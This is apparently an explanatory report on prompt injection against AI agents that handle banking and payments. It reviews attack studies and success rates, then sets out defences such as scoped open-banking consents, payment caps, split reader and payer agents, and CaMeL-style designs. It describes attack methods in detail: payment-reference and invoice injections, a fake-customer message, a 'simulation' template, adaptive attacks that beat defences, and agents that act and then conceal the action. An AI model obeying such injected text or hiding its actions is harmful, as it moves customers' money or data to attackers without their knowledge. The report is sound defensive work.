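Such tests usually follow the design of AgentDojo, a framework that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024. It has 97 user tasks and 629 security test cases in four settings, including a simulated bank. In the bank, the agent has 11 tools. Some read the balance, past and scheduled payments, the customer's profile or a file such as a bill. Others send money, schedule or change a payment, or change the password and profile.

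The banking suite combines 16 user tasks with 9 attacker goals, which gives 144 pairs. In one user task, the customer asks the agent to pay a bill saved as a text file. The tester replaces part of the bill with an instruction to send money to the attacker's account. The agent then reads the file and calls whatever tools it chooses, and the simulated bank records each change. Afterwards, ordinary code checks the records separately for the payment the customer requested and the payment to the attacker.

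Both checks are necessary because an agent that refused every task would be secure but useless. AgentDojo therefore reports three numbers. Benign utility is the share of the customer's tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it. Utility under attack is the share of pairs in which the agent completes the customer's task and does nothing harmful. The attack success rate counts a pair as a success for the attacker even if the agent also completes the customer's task, for example by paying both the bill and the attacker.

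AgentDojo's best-known attack is a message that claims to come from the customer, addresses the model by name, and asks it to do one other thing before the original task. The standard wording is more than 200 characters long even without the attacker's instruction, so it would fit easily into an invoice but not into the reference field of a single euro payment.

### Personal data from a banking agent

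In *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents*, Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues (2025) used the same bank and message but changed the attacker's goal to making the agent email the customer's data to an outsider. They tested six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on all 16 user tasks, with four versions of the attacker's request for each task. Three of the versions asked for the password, alone or with other data.

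On average, the attacks succeeded about 20 per cent of the time against most models and 40 per cent of the time against Llama-4 (17B). Success varied widely with what the message requested. Messages that did not mention a password succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet 93 per cent of the time, while those that asked only for the password failed every time against every model except Llama-4. Models often refused to reveal the password but still gave the balance or address requested in the same sentence. They seem to have learned in training to keep passwords secret, but not bank balances.

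Some of these successes may be less serious than they sound. Alizadeh and colleagues count an attack as successful if the model responds to the injected instruction and discloses data. In the sample responses they print, the agent states the balance and city in its answer rather than sending an email. Zhou and colleagues use a stricter definition, which does not count an answer that only the customer sees as a leak.

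The attack worked slightly better when the message contained the customer's real name. On GPT-4o, it succeeded 12.7 per cent of the time with no names, 15.8 per cent with the customer's name and 16.8 per cent with the model's name as well. A wrong name reduced the rate to 11.1 per cent. The differences are small, but someone who has a customer's account number usually has the name too.

The researchers then added 32 banking tasks, for a total of 48, and tested GPT-4o again. The average attack success rate was about 15 per cent. Tasks that retrieved account information or dealt with authorisation were more vulnerable than transfers. Two defences that had stopped every attack on the original 16 tasks failed to stop some on the larger set, which suggests that a perfect score on a small test is unreliable.

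### What persistent attackers achieve

Testing a single fixed message is a poor measure of how often an attacker who keeps rewriting it would succeed. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition that the security company Gray Swan AI ran with AI developers and government institutes. The 464 participants competed for a share of $40,000 in prizes. They made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts (about 3.2 per cent) succeeded.

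The 41 scenarios covered agents that use tools (in finance and healthcare, for example), write code or operate a computer through its screen. Participants saw the conversation up to the point where their text would appear and knew which action they had to cause. They did not know which model they were attacking, but they could see its response and revise their text before submitting it for judging. In most scenarios, they had to make the agent take the harmful action and also give a final answer with no sign of it. Code checked the action, and a language model graded the answer.

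Attacks succeeded most often against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5 per cent, and least often against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5 per cent of about 12,000 attempts. Participants still succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Agents that use tools, as a banking agent does, were the most vulnerable type, with an average attack success rate of 4.8 per cent. Coding agents were the least vulnerable, at 2.5 per cent.

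These rates understate the danger for payments because they exclude attacks that the agent disclosed, even though an agent that reports an instant transfer to a thief has already sent the money. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts, but its final answer met the conditions for a successful attack in only about half of those cases. More robust models such as Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 took the action in 1 to 3 per cent of attempts.

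However, the participants knew much more than a stranger would. Someone who sends a one-cent transfer cannot see what the customer has asked the agent or which tools it has. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound for attacks that get one turn. A fraudster could recover some of this advantage by opening an account at the same bank, or subscribing to the same assistant, to practise.

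### A working agent with a wallet

AgentDojo uses simulated money and accounts. *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) tested OpenClaw, a personal AI agent, on a rented server with working email, chat and web access, and a real wallet for the cryptocurrency Solana with a limited test balance. The attacker had five goals: to steal wallet files, disable the firewall, run a hostile program, forward a summary of the inbox and transfer cryptocurrency.

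The researchers ran 169 cases on each of five models. The total success rates ranged from 10.7 to 29.6 per cent, but much of that came from one flaw in how OpenClaw handled group chats. The last column leaves out group chats and links to code repositories, and covers only text in emails, local files and a web page:

| Model | All 169 cases | Emails, files and web page (150 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.7% | 0.7% |
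| Kimi K2.5 | 16.6% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 27.2% | 18.0% |
| GLM-5 | 27.8% | 18.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.6% | 20.7% |

Every group-chat attack succeeded. The researchers tried each goal once in WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack, so the cryptocurrency transfer succeeded in all three apps with all five models. Zhao and colleagues traced this to how OpenClaw labelled messages. It marked the output of tools as tool output, but passed messages from anyone in the group to the model as if the user had written them, so a stranger could give the agent orders.

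An agent normally receives a payment reference as tool output, so the last column is the better guide to open banking. But an app that pasted a list of transactions into the user's message could recreate the group-chat flaw with any model. Of Opus 4.6's 18 failures, 15 came from group chats, two from code repositories and only one from the other 150 cases.

Zscaler tested agent payments using a malicious website it had found in use. The site posed as documentation for a software library and presented a $3 licence as the way to fix an error. It repeated this claim in hidden text and in structured data meant for search engines. Zscaler gave an agent a web browser and a payment tool, told it to help developers with coding problems and set no spending limit. The test ran in a sandbox with no real money.

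Four of the 26 models paid: Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, Llama 3.2 90B Vision Instruct, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. This is about 15 per cent of the models, which is not comparable with 15 per cent of attempts. The test used one particular page, and different wording might have deceived other models.

Zscaler also asked the models to judge a site that impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. No model trusted the fake when the real site was available for comparison. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 trusted the fake when it was presented with other web sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 trusted it when it was presented alone. An agent that pays invoices might benefit from a similar comparison, such as checking the account number on an invoice against the one the customer last used for that supplier.

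### The same model in different software

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) tested 19 models as agents that type commands into a computer terminal. The 40 tasks included fixing software, managing files and setting up servers, but none involved banking. The 56 attacks included stealing credentials and creating administrator accounts. The researchers placed the malicious text where an agent would come across it while working, such as in a configuration file or a program's output.

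Across 26,220 runs without added defences, a language model judged 19.6 per cent of attacks successful on average. Automated checks for concrete evidence, such as a stolen file, gave a success rate of 15.4 per cent. Rates for individual models ranged from 3.2 to 41.9 per cent by the language model's judgement. The lowest rate, for Claude Sonnet 4.6, is misleading because a cost limit cut its runs short; the automated checks gave it a rate of 11.4 per cent.

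A more capable model is not necessarily safer. Attacks succeeded against GPT-5 26.3 per cent of the time, compared with 8.4 per cent for the smaller GPT-5-Nano. GPT-5 often treated the injected instruction as a legitimate step in the job. It also completed the user's task in 94.3 per cent of the attacked runs, so a customer would have little reason to suspect that anything was wrong.

The software around the model also affected the results. Nguyen and colleagues ran their main tests in a simple agent called Mini-SWE-Agent. They then repeated 456 combinations of model, task and attack in which the attack had succeeded, this time using two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI. Only 102 of the attacks (22.4 per cent) succeeded again. A bank that chooses a model from a published ranking should therefore test it inside its own product.

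INFUSE also compares five defences on 20 attacks and a group of tasks chosen because agents often failed them. This explains the high starting rate:

| Defence | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 58.2% |
| Explicit instructions to resist injection | 14.3% |
| Markers around outside text | 25.7% |
| Rewording outside text | 41.9% |
| Qwen Guard, a safety classifier | 43.8% |
| Llama Guard, a safety classifier | 44.0% |

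The simplest defence, a set of extra instructions to the model, worked best, but it still let through one attack in seven. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite completed more tasks with it, while Gemma 3 12B completed fewer. Rewording the text made two models more vulnerable. The classifiers did poorly, perhaps because they were built to detect harmful conversation rather than commands hidden in files.

Zhao and colleagues reduced the success rate of their attacks on GPT-5.3-Codex to zero by combining a text filter with rules on tool calls. During ordinary work, the rules delayed or blocked only nine of 899 calls. But the researchers wrote the rules for the attacks in their test and warn against reading the result as general protection. A real attacker can study a defence and look for a way around it, and Dziemian and colleagues point out that such adaptive attacks have beaten defences with reported attack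 success rates of zero.

### Results for newer models

Developers report much better results for their newer models. In the system card describing its safety tests of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic says the model had the lowest attack success rate yet on a Gray Swan benchmark. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the company's September 2026 system card, reports a further improvement against indirect injection.

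Anthropic also commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test coding agents in 72 scenarios in July 2026. According to a passage Willison quotes, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. The models ran in Claude Code's auto mode, so the result applies to the whole product. The test predates Claude Fable 5.2. That model's November system card has its own section on prompt injection, according to the contents list in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

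Zero successes in 720 attempts is a strong result, but even if all the attempts were independent and aimed at one model, the true rate could still be as high as 0.4 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. Attempts within one scenario probably resemble each other. If each scenario counts as only one independent trial, the upper limit is about 4 per cent. The result is therefore compatible with the 0.5 per cent success rate of attacks on Opus 4.5 in the public competition.

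The newer models are probably harder to deceive than the older ones, some of which failed in a fifth or more of cases. How much banking agents have improved is less certain. Of the three types of agent in the competition, attacks succeeded least often against coding agents, which developers have had more practice at defending.

### Cheap repetition

An attacker who can retry for one cent does not need a high success rate. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At Opus 4.5's rate of 0.5 per cent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39 per cent. Those attempts would cost €1 as one-cent transfers, assuming the sender's bank charges no fees. At the competition's average rate for agents that use tools, ten attempts would give the same chance for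 ten cents.

Repeated attacks are not independent of one another, as results for Claude Opus 4.6 illustrate. VentureBeat reports that a single attack on the model succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time when it operated a graphical interface without safeguards. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 would be 98 per cent. The measured rate after 200 attempts was 78.6 per cent, or 57.1 per cent with safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. Attacks evidently fail in some situations however often they are repeated, but succeed within a few attempts in others.

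The same would be true of repeated transfers to one customer. If the customer's app removes payment references before the model reads the records, the hundredth transfer will fail like the first. The agent may also receive many references in one list, so 100 transfers would amount to far fewer than 100 separate attempts. And a customer who sees 100 one-cent payments from a stranger may well call the bank.

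Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker. A text that has worked once is likely to work again, so an attacker who has found one has better odds than one in 200 on later attempts. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same model, at least half succeeded again for the Claude and GPT models. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44 to 81 per cent of the time on the other models. One template, which told the model it was in a simulation, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes.

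Attacks repeated across many customers are more worrying than attacks repeated against one. Suppose an attacker sends one cent to each of 10,000 people whose agents will read the payment reference, at a total cost of €100. If the average success rate is 0.5 per cent, the expected number of successes is 50, whether or not the attempts are independent. But if all 10,000 people use the same app and model, the outcomes will tend to be similar. Most texts might deceive almost none of the agents, while an occasional one deceives thousands. The attacker would first need 10,000 account numbers and a bank that did not notice the transfers.

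### The missing measurements

None of these studies used a live open-banking connection. Blue41 and Positive Security showed that attacks on real banks' assistants were possible, but they did not measure how often the attacks worked. The studies also tested few texts short enough to fit into a payment reference, the only channel that anyone with an account number can use.

The studies also leave out the bank's checks. In AgentDojo, the money moves as soon as the agent calls the payment tool, and payments from a cryptocurrency wallet don't go through a bank. A European bank would usually compare the payee's name with the account, look for signs of fraud and ask the customer to approve the payment. If a deceived agent prepared a false payment in 5 per cent of attacks and customers rejected nine out of ten of those payments, the final rate would be 0.5 per cent. The nine out of ten is only an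 example, because none of these studies measured how many customers would notice a false payment.

The success rates for data theft need less adjustment, because an agent can leak transaction data through email or a web link without going through an approval screen at the bank.

Real-world losses are also unknown, and banks may not recognise them as agent-related. If an agent copies a false account number from an invoice and the customer approves the payment, the bank's records will look much like those of ordinary invoice fraud.

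## Limiting what the agent can see and spend

Even a good model will probably follow an injected instruction occasionally, but a limit that the bank enforces still holds. That limit can only be as narrow as the permissions the bank's interface offers.

### What a read permission includes

The British open banking standard has one OAuth scope for reading account data, "accounts". A separate consent sets the finer limits, and the provider registers it with the bank before the customer approves it. According to the *Account and Transaction API Specification* from Open Banking Limited, which maintains the standard, this consent records a list of permissions, an expiry date and how far back the provider may read.

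The permissions let a provider request records of incoming payments, outgoing payments or both, in basic or detailed form. Open Banking UK requires banks to withhold nine parts of a transaction record from providers that lack the detailed permission. These include the free-text narrative, the merchant's name and category, the payer and payee, and the balance after the transaction.

The basic permission therefore removes the field where a payer's message would normally appear, but the payer's text could still get through two optional fields: a transaction reference of up to 210 characters and an address of up to 70. The specification suggests putting a payment system's identifier in the reference field, which would be harmless, but does not rule out the payer's own words. Open Banking Limited's *Permissions & Data Clusters for AIS journeys* (2026) also lists "Reference" among the information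 that basic access includes, so it is unclear whether the message is withheld. A developer would have to send a test transfer to each bank to see where the message appears.

With basic access, an agent still sees amounts, dates, the direction of each payment and, where the bank supplies it, a code for the type of transaction. It can work out whether the customer spends more than they earn and, with the separate balance permission, estimate whether they can afford a boiler repair. But it cannot sort spending into rent and groceries, or explain an unfamiliar payment. It also loses the merchant category, which is unfortunate because a code of three or four characters could hardly contain an instruction. The standard puts the category under the same permission as the merchant's name, and a provider cannot request part of a permission. Open Banking Limited presents this as a practical compromise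 that lets providers be selective while giving customers an acceptable level of detail when they consent.

Letting the agent see payments in only one direction may be more useful against strangers. An agent that only tracks spending could request details of outgoing payments and no incoming ones. It would see which merchants the customer paid but not a one-cent transfer from a stranger. It would also miss salaries and refunds, and a seller's text could still reach it through a payment the customer made.

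The Berlin Group's *NextGenPSD2 XS2A Framework Implementation Guidelines* (2019) divide access mainly by account. As Seeligerbank's *AdditionalInformationAccess Data Type* shows, a customer's consent has separate entries for account details, balances and transactions, so the customer can share one account's balance and another's transactions. It has no basic level of transaction access that would share less detail. The consent also sets an expiry date and a maximum number of calls per day.

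| Can the consent limit this? | British standard | Berlin Group |
|---|---|---|
| Balances without transactions | Yes | Yes, for each account |
| Free text in transactions | Mostly, through basic access | No |
| Incoming or outgoing payments only | Yes | No |
| Period of transactions | Yes | No, the provider chooses dates in each request |
| Expiry date | Yes | Yes |

A single Berlin Group consent can also request all PSD2 data on all accounts. A sample consent in *Use our Sandbox Dataset*, a developer guide from the French bank Neuflize OBC, does this and allows access up to four times a day until December 2030. The sample is only test data, but developers often start from such samples.

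### Requests for one payment or one month

A scope in basic OAuth is a short label such as "accounts", which has no room for an amount or a payee. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, define a more precise alternative, also known as RFC 9396. The provider sends the bank a structured list of what it wants to do. A request to pay the 480-euro roofing invoice could look like this:

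```json
[{
  "type": "payment_initiation",
  "actions": ["initiate", "status"],
  "instructedAmount": {"currency": "EUR", "amount": "480.00"},
  "creditorName": "Weber Roofing",
  "creditorAccount": {"iban": "[the roofer's account number]"}
}]
```

The bank uses these details to ask for the customer's consent, then issues a token limited to them. An agent that later reads a malicious instruction cannot use this token to pay someone else. The request can also include the payment reference, which would make it harder for a deceived agent to hide stolen data in the reference of a genuine payment. However, if the agent copied the wrong account number from a forged invoice, the token will authorise a payment to that account.

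A request to read one month of transactions could look like this:

```json
[{
  "type": "account_information",
  "actions": ["read_transactions"],
  "identifier": "household-account",
  "dateFrom": "2026-11-01",
  "dateTo": "2026-11-30"
}]
```

RFC 9396 has no standard fields for dates, but it lets each interface add its own. The two date fields here were added this way, and their names come from the Berlin Group's read requests. A bank that does not recognise a field must reject the request rather than ignore the dates and issue a broader token.

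Limiting an agent to transactions from a set date range, such as November, reduces how much it can leak if it is deceived. It also keeps the agent from reading malicious payment references from other months, but the agent can still read one that arrived in November.

Developers need to take care when they combine permissions, because a single object in a request grants every listed action on every listed type of data. Lodderstedt and colleagues give the example of an object that lists "read" and "write" as actions and "contacts" and "photos" as data, which grants all four combinations. An app that should read contacts but change only photos must send two separate objects. Similarly, a banking request that puts two accounts and both "read" and "pay" in one object could let an agent pay from an account it was only supposed to read.

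A provider can also request a token that permits less than the customer approved. If the customer agreed to share balances and transactions, the provider could obtain a token for balances alone and give the agent only that token. The original approval stays in place for later tasks. This limits the agent only if ordinary software keeps the refresh token, because an agent that held it could request access to transactions too. The bank has to write its own rules for deciding whether one request is narrower than another, since RFC 9396 provides no general method.

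Several open-finance systems already use these requests, including the one in the United Arab Emirates, according to Nordic APIs' *Can AI Agents Work With Open Finance*.

### Payments with a cap

If the customer has to approve every payment, an agent cannot pay bills overnight. The United Kingdom's variable recurring payments (VRPs) avoid this. The customer authenticates once at the bank and approves a set of limits. A licensed provider can then start payments within those limits while the customer is absent. Open Banking Limited's *Domestic VRP consents* requires a maximum for each payment and at least one maximum for the total paid over a period, which can range from a day to a year.

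Open Banking Limited's *Variable Recurring Payments / Sweeping FAQs* state that the provider must not submit a payment that exceeds the limits, and that the bank must not execute one. The bank's duty matters more here, because the provider may be the firm running the deceived agent. The provider also cannot raise the limits of an existing VRP consent, because higher limits require a new one. By contrast, an agent that can change settings in a banking app might be able to raise an ordinary spending limit.

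Suppose a consent allows £100 per payment and £1,000 per calendar month, two amounts that the FAQs use as examples. A deceived agent could make ten payments of £100 in a month, and the bank would refuse the eleventh. The limit per payment does not reduce this total. It only forces the attacker to make more payments, which may be easier to notice. For an attack that continues undetected, the greatest possible loss is:

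**£1,000 × the number of calendar months in which the attack is active**

An attacker who started on 31 December could take £1,000 that day and another £1,000 on 1 January. If nobody noticed until the end of March, the total could reach £4,000 over four calendar months. The customer's genuine payments under the same consent count towards the limits, so the loss would often be smaller.

Adding a limit over a shorter period reduces the loss from sudden theft. With only a £1,000 monthly limit, a thief could take £2,000 in two days, on the last day of one month and the first day of the next. A £100 daily limit reduces that loss to £200. A consent can include up to six limits, one for each period length, and banks must support all of them. The limit for the first calendar period is proportional to the days left in it, so a consent that starts on 16 November allows £500 for the rest of that month.

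These totals apply to each consent separately, so a customer who has given two has a limit of £1,000 per month on each. A consent with no end date continues indefinitely, and the rule that makes customers periodically renew read access does not apply to it.

An outsider may not be able to steal any of this money, because a VRP that skips authentication for individual payments has a fixed payee. An agent could be tricked into overpaying an electricity company, but not into paying a stranger. The EU's technical standards set no maximum for the trusted-payee exemption, and the British consent in effect adds one. Another type of VRP lets the provider choose a different payee each time, but the provider must then authenticate the customer itself, under a contract with the bank.

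The only VRPs that the nine largest British banks have to offer are for "sweeping", which means moving money between a customer's own accounts. An agent limited to sweeping could still move the rent money into savings the day before the rent is due. Paying a business requires a commercial VRP, which depends on agreements between firms. *Creating a cVRP Consent*, a guide from the payment company Modulr, includes a sample consent with one fixed merchant and limits of £250 per payment and £1,000 per calendar month. Commercial VRPs are still at an early stage. The Payments Association's *The state of open banking payments in the UK in 2026* lists them among the drivers of the market's next phase of growth.

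### A separate account for the agent

A customer can also limit losses by setting aside money for the agent in a separate account. Robinhood (2026), an American brokerage, opened its platform to outside agents on 27 May. Customers connect an agent through MCP and put money into a dedicated trading account, the only one in which the agent can trade. They can disconnect the agent with one tap, but the amount in the account limits the loss even before anyone notices a problem.

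Losses may exceed that amount. The service began with shares but has since added options and cryptocurrency, according to the financial comparison site Finder. Robinhood warns in its general disclosures that some complex options strategies can lose more than the original investment.

An attacker could also profit without withdrawing anything. Someone who owned a rarely traded share could plant text online that persuades agents to buy it, then sell once their purchases raise the price. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* includes a sample prompt for searching news and industry reports and building a portfolio of "little-known tickers", which is the sort of task this attack would target.

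The trading account limits the money a connected agent can use, but the agent can still read the balances, positions, transactions and account numbers of all the customer's Robinhood accounts. A customer who deposits $200 as an experiment may therefore expose the details of a much larger portfolio.

Robinhood's credit card for agents has tighter limits on data. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Credit Card*, the agent sees only the virtual card that the customer creates for it, including its number, settings and past purchases. Customers who choose not to approve each purchase must set a monthly limit. The agent could still leak the card number, but the customer can delete the card without affecting their main one.

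| Form of access | Greatest loss | What the agent can read |
|---|---|---|
| Token for one payment | The approved amount | No transactions |
| VRP of £100 per payment and £1,000 per calendar month | £1,000 for each month of the attack, normally to a fixed payee | No transactions |
| Robinhood trading account | Usually the money in it | All the customer's Robinhood accounts |
| Robinhood card without purchase approvals | The monthly limit for each month of the attack | That card only |

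European customers can do something similar at an ordinary bank by opening a second current account without an overdraft, keeping a few hundred euros in it and giving the agent's provider access only to that account.

A second account also has a new number. If the customer does not share it, strangers cannot easily send a one-cent transfer with a malicious reference, although people and firms paid from the account may learn it. The customer should avoid automatic top-ups, because each one adds to the possible loss until someone notices the attack.

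In American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*, Chris Ward, head of enterprise payments at the American bank Truist, points out that corporate treasury systems already give software limited, logged authority to move money. He expects consumers' agents to need similar permissions and limits set by banks.

### Keeping reading and paying apart

British interfaces use one scope for reading accounts and another for payments, and PSD2 treats the two as separate services, but a firm licensed for both can still combine them. Lodderstedt and colleagues show a single request for permission to read transactions and make a payment, and the resulting token can carry both permissions.

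Using separate tokens for reading account data and making payments limits the damage if one is stolen or misused. It also lets the customer cancel payment access without losing the spending overview. But it does not stop prompt injection if one agent holds both tokens, because the agent can still read a stranger's instruction in the account data and make a payment in response.

The safer arrangement uses two agents. The reading agent sees transactions and answers questions but has no payment tool, and preferably no email or web access. The paying agent receives the customer's request and a list of known payees but never sees the transaction history. A malicious payment reference can then reach only the reading agent, which cannot make payments.

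The paying agent may not need to read the account even to check whether it holds enough money. The VRP interface lets a provider ask whether a particular amount is available, and the bank answers only yes or no. That answer reveals much less than a balance and contains no text written by strangers.

Some tasks still require the agents to communicate. If a customer says "pay the roofer the same as last time", the paying agent needs the previous amount from the payment history. A written explanation from the reading agent could contain injected instructions, so sending only the number is safer. An attacker might still cause the reading agent to send a false number, but the paying agent would take the payee from the customer's own list.

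Separating the agents does less to protect invoice payments, because a new supplier's account number still has to come from the invoice.

### When the purpose changes with each question

Narrow permissions suit an app with one job, but a general assistant may need different data for every question. In an example from FDX, a customer gives an assistant access to their checking account for budgeting, then asks whether they are paying too much for insurance. The assistant decides it needs the full account history, including insurance payments outside its current permission. A conventional app would have to register again and obtain new consent to get this data.

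Developers can avoid stopping to ask for more permissions later by requesting them all at the start. FDX warns that if developers request too few, agents may go back to using customers' passwords. A strict system could therefore leave customers less safe overall.

If narrow permissions halved the expected harm from an agent and password access multiplied it by ten, the narrow system would do more harm overall if just over 5 per cent of customers switched to passwords. These figures are invented, and FDX gives no estimate of how many people would switch. American banks found many customers sharing passwords in 2026, but that does not show that narrow permissions caused it.

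One option is to grant access for each task and let it expire soon afterwards. FDX mentions time-limited delegation and extra authentication for high-risk actions among the ideas under discussion. The IETF's proposed standard *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (2026) would make such access easier to request. When a token does not permit an action, the bank's server could return a description of the permission needed, which the app could use directly in a new request.

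In the insurance example, the bank would refuse the request for older transactions and state which permission is missing. The app would send the customer to the bank to approve access to a year of outgoing payments, then receive a token that expires within an hour. In the EU, this step does not have to add a login, because banks must already authenticate the customer before a provider can read transactions more than 90 days old.

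Granting access per task has two weaknesses. Frequent requests could teach customers to approve without reading. An injected instruction could also lead the agent to ask for more access, and the agent would learn from the bank's reply exactly what to request. The app should therefore determine what access a question requires before the agent reads any untrusted text, and treat later requests for more access as suspicious.

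The provider can interrupt the customer less often by obtaining one broader approval and giving the agent a narrower token for each question. The customer then has to trust the provider's software to choose the right token, but the agent still sees less at any one time.

FDX's objection is much stronger for reading data than for making payments. Answering a question about insurance may require unexpected data, but it doesn't require a higher spending limit. Payment caps can also be adjusted for each customer. British rules require a provider either to let customers choose their own VRP limits or to let them change the amounts it suggests.

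## Agent designs that keep untrusted text from choosing actions

Narrow permissions limit the damage a deceived agent can do, but they do not make the agent harder to deceive. Developers have mostly tried to prevent deception by helping the model notice or ignore injected instructions. Some newer designs work even if the model does not notice them, because the software around the model prevents untrusted text from determining which tools the agent uses.

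### Marking, filtering and training

The simplest measure is to tell the model which text is data, not instructions. The agent's software puts markers around everything a tool returns, or repeats the customer's request after it so that the model reads the genuine instruction last. In tests by Wang and colleagues, simple measures like these changed an agent's running time by at most about 6 per cent. They made attacks less likely to succeed in several studies, but the model can still ignore them.

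Developers can also use a classifier, a separate model that filters out suspected injections. Classifiers are popular because developers can add them without changing the agent.

Developers can also train the model on examples of injections, teaching it to continue the user's task. Nguyen and colleagues tested Meta-SecAlign, a version of the Llama model trained this way. The attack success rate fell from 25.8 to 11.5 per cent for the smaller model and from 29.6 to 7.8 per cent for the larger one. But the attacks were not designed to overcome this training.

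Attacks succeed far more often when attackers adapt them to a defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 defences, some against injection and others against users who try to make a model produce harmful content. The defences included markers, classifiers, training and hidden test signals that an attacker supposedly could not anticipate. In the original evaluations, attack success rates were near zero for most of them. The researchers revised the attacks against each defence, using automated search and a competition with more than 500 people, and success rates rose above 90 per cent for most defences. On AgentDojo, the framework with the simulated bank, the success rate originally reported against Meta-SecAlign was 2 per cent, and an adaptive attack reached 96 per cent.

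These attackers had many attempts, plenty of computing power and, in some tests, the classifier's score as feedback, so the 90 per cent figure does not predict how often attacks on real bank customers would succeed. Adding more classifiers did not solve the problem, but Nasr and colleagues still consider them useful against unsophisticated attacks. A bank has good reason to use a classifier, provided it designs the rest of the agent assuming that some injections will get through.

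### Choosing the actions before reading the text

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) describes six designs based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, the software must make it impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action.

In the strictest design, called an action selector, the model translates a request into one of a few fixed actions and never sees the result. If a customer asks "am I overdrawn?", the model opens the balance screen. Malicious text in a payment reference cannot affect the model because the model never reads it. But this also means the assistant cannot explain a payment or add up the month's grocery spending.

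A *plan-then-execute* agent can do more. The model lists the tool calls it will make before it reads any outside text, and the software allows no others. Suppose a customer asks the agent to check that a refund has arrived and move the same amount to savings. The plan contains one call to list transactions and one transfer to savings. If a payment reference contains an instruction to pay a bill instead, the software blocks that payment because it isn't in the plan. The reference could still contain a false refund amount, which the model might use for the transfer.

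The *dual LLM* design, which Willison proposed in 2023, resembles the split between a reading agent and a paying agent. A planner receives the customer's request and calls the tools, while a reader without tools handles all untrusted text. Ordinary software stores the reader's answers under names such as REFUND_AMOUNT. The planner can order a transfer of REFUND_AMOUNT without seeing the figure, which the software fills in when it makes the call. Instructions in the untrusted text therefore cannot reach the planner, though a false refund amount could still end up in the transfer.

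Developers can use a separate reader for each document. In an accounts department, each of 30 invoices could go to its own reader, which would return only a number or a yes or no. A malicious invoice could then misstate its own amount but could not alter the results for the other 29.

### "Pay this invoice" in CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published CaMeL in 2025. It combines the two models with a check on where each value came from. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works and extend it. In CaMeL the planner writes its plan as a short computer program. For the request "pay this invoice", a simplified version could look like this:

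```python
invoice = read_file("invoice.pdf")
details = ask_reader("Find the account number and the amount", invoice)
send_money(recipient=details.account, amount=details.amount)
```

The planner writes all three lines using only the request and the file's name. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs them one at a time.

On the first line, the interpreter opens the file and labels its contents as untrusted. On the second, it passes the contents to the reader, which must answer in a fixed form with one field for the account number and one for the amount. The interpreter labels both values with their source.

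Suppose the 480-euro roofing invoice contains hidden text that gives J. Novak's account number, and the attacker has also added an instruction to send Novak a second payment of 50 euros. This instruction fails because the reader has no payment tool, its answer has no field for another payment, and the program contains only one line that sends money.

The false account number can still affect the payment, because the program needs an account number and the reader may return Novak's. The interpreter would then run the third line as the planner wrote it and send 480 euros to Novak. The attacker would have chosen the payee, even though CaMeL protected the choice of action.

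This is why CaMeL also needs rules. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels on the inputs against a rule for that tool. Nikolaou and colleagues give one for payments:

**AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))**

Under this rule, the agent may never send money if the payee or the amount depends on untrusted data. The rule stops the payment to Novak. It also stops the payment of an honest invoice, because the roofer's real account number comes from the same kind of document, and the label records only where a number came from, not whether it is correct.

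A more practical rule would accept payees only from the customer's own records. If the customer says "pay Weber Roofing's invoice", the planner can take the name from the request and have the software look up the saved account number. Only the amount then has to come from the invoice, and a second rule can cap it. This works for suppliers the customer has paid before. For a new supplier, somebody has to confirm the account number another way, such as by calling a phone number that did not come from the invoice.

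The protection against extra payments also depends on how the customer words the request. For "pay all the invoices in my mailbox", the planner would write a loop that makes one payment per invoice, so an attacker could add a payment by sending another invoice, without any hidden instruction. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which applies the idea to agents that operate a computer, states that the guarantee holds only if the reader does not control which steps the program runs.

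Customers can also break the separation by accident. CaMeL treats whatever the customer types as trusted, so if a customer pastes an invoice's text into the chat, that text goes to the planner.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) presents a mathematical model of agents with this kind of protection and proves that, in the model, changing untrusted data cannot change any value that the system treats as trusted. The proof is a good reason to rely on the mechanism, but developers must still decide which data should be labeled as trusted.

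### Labels without a fixed program

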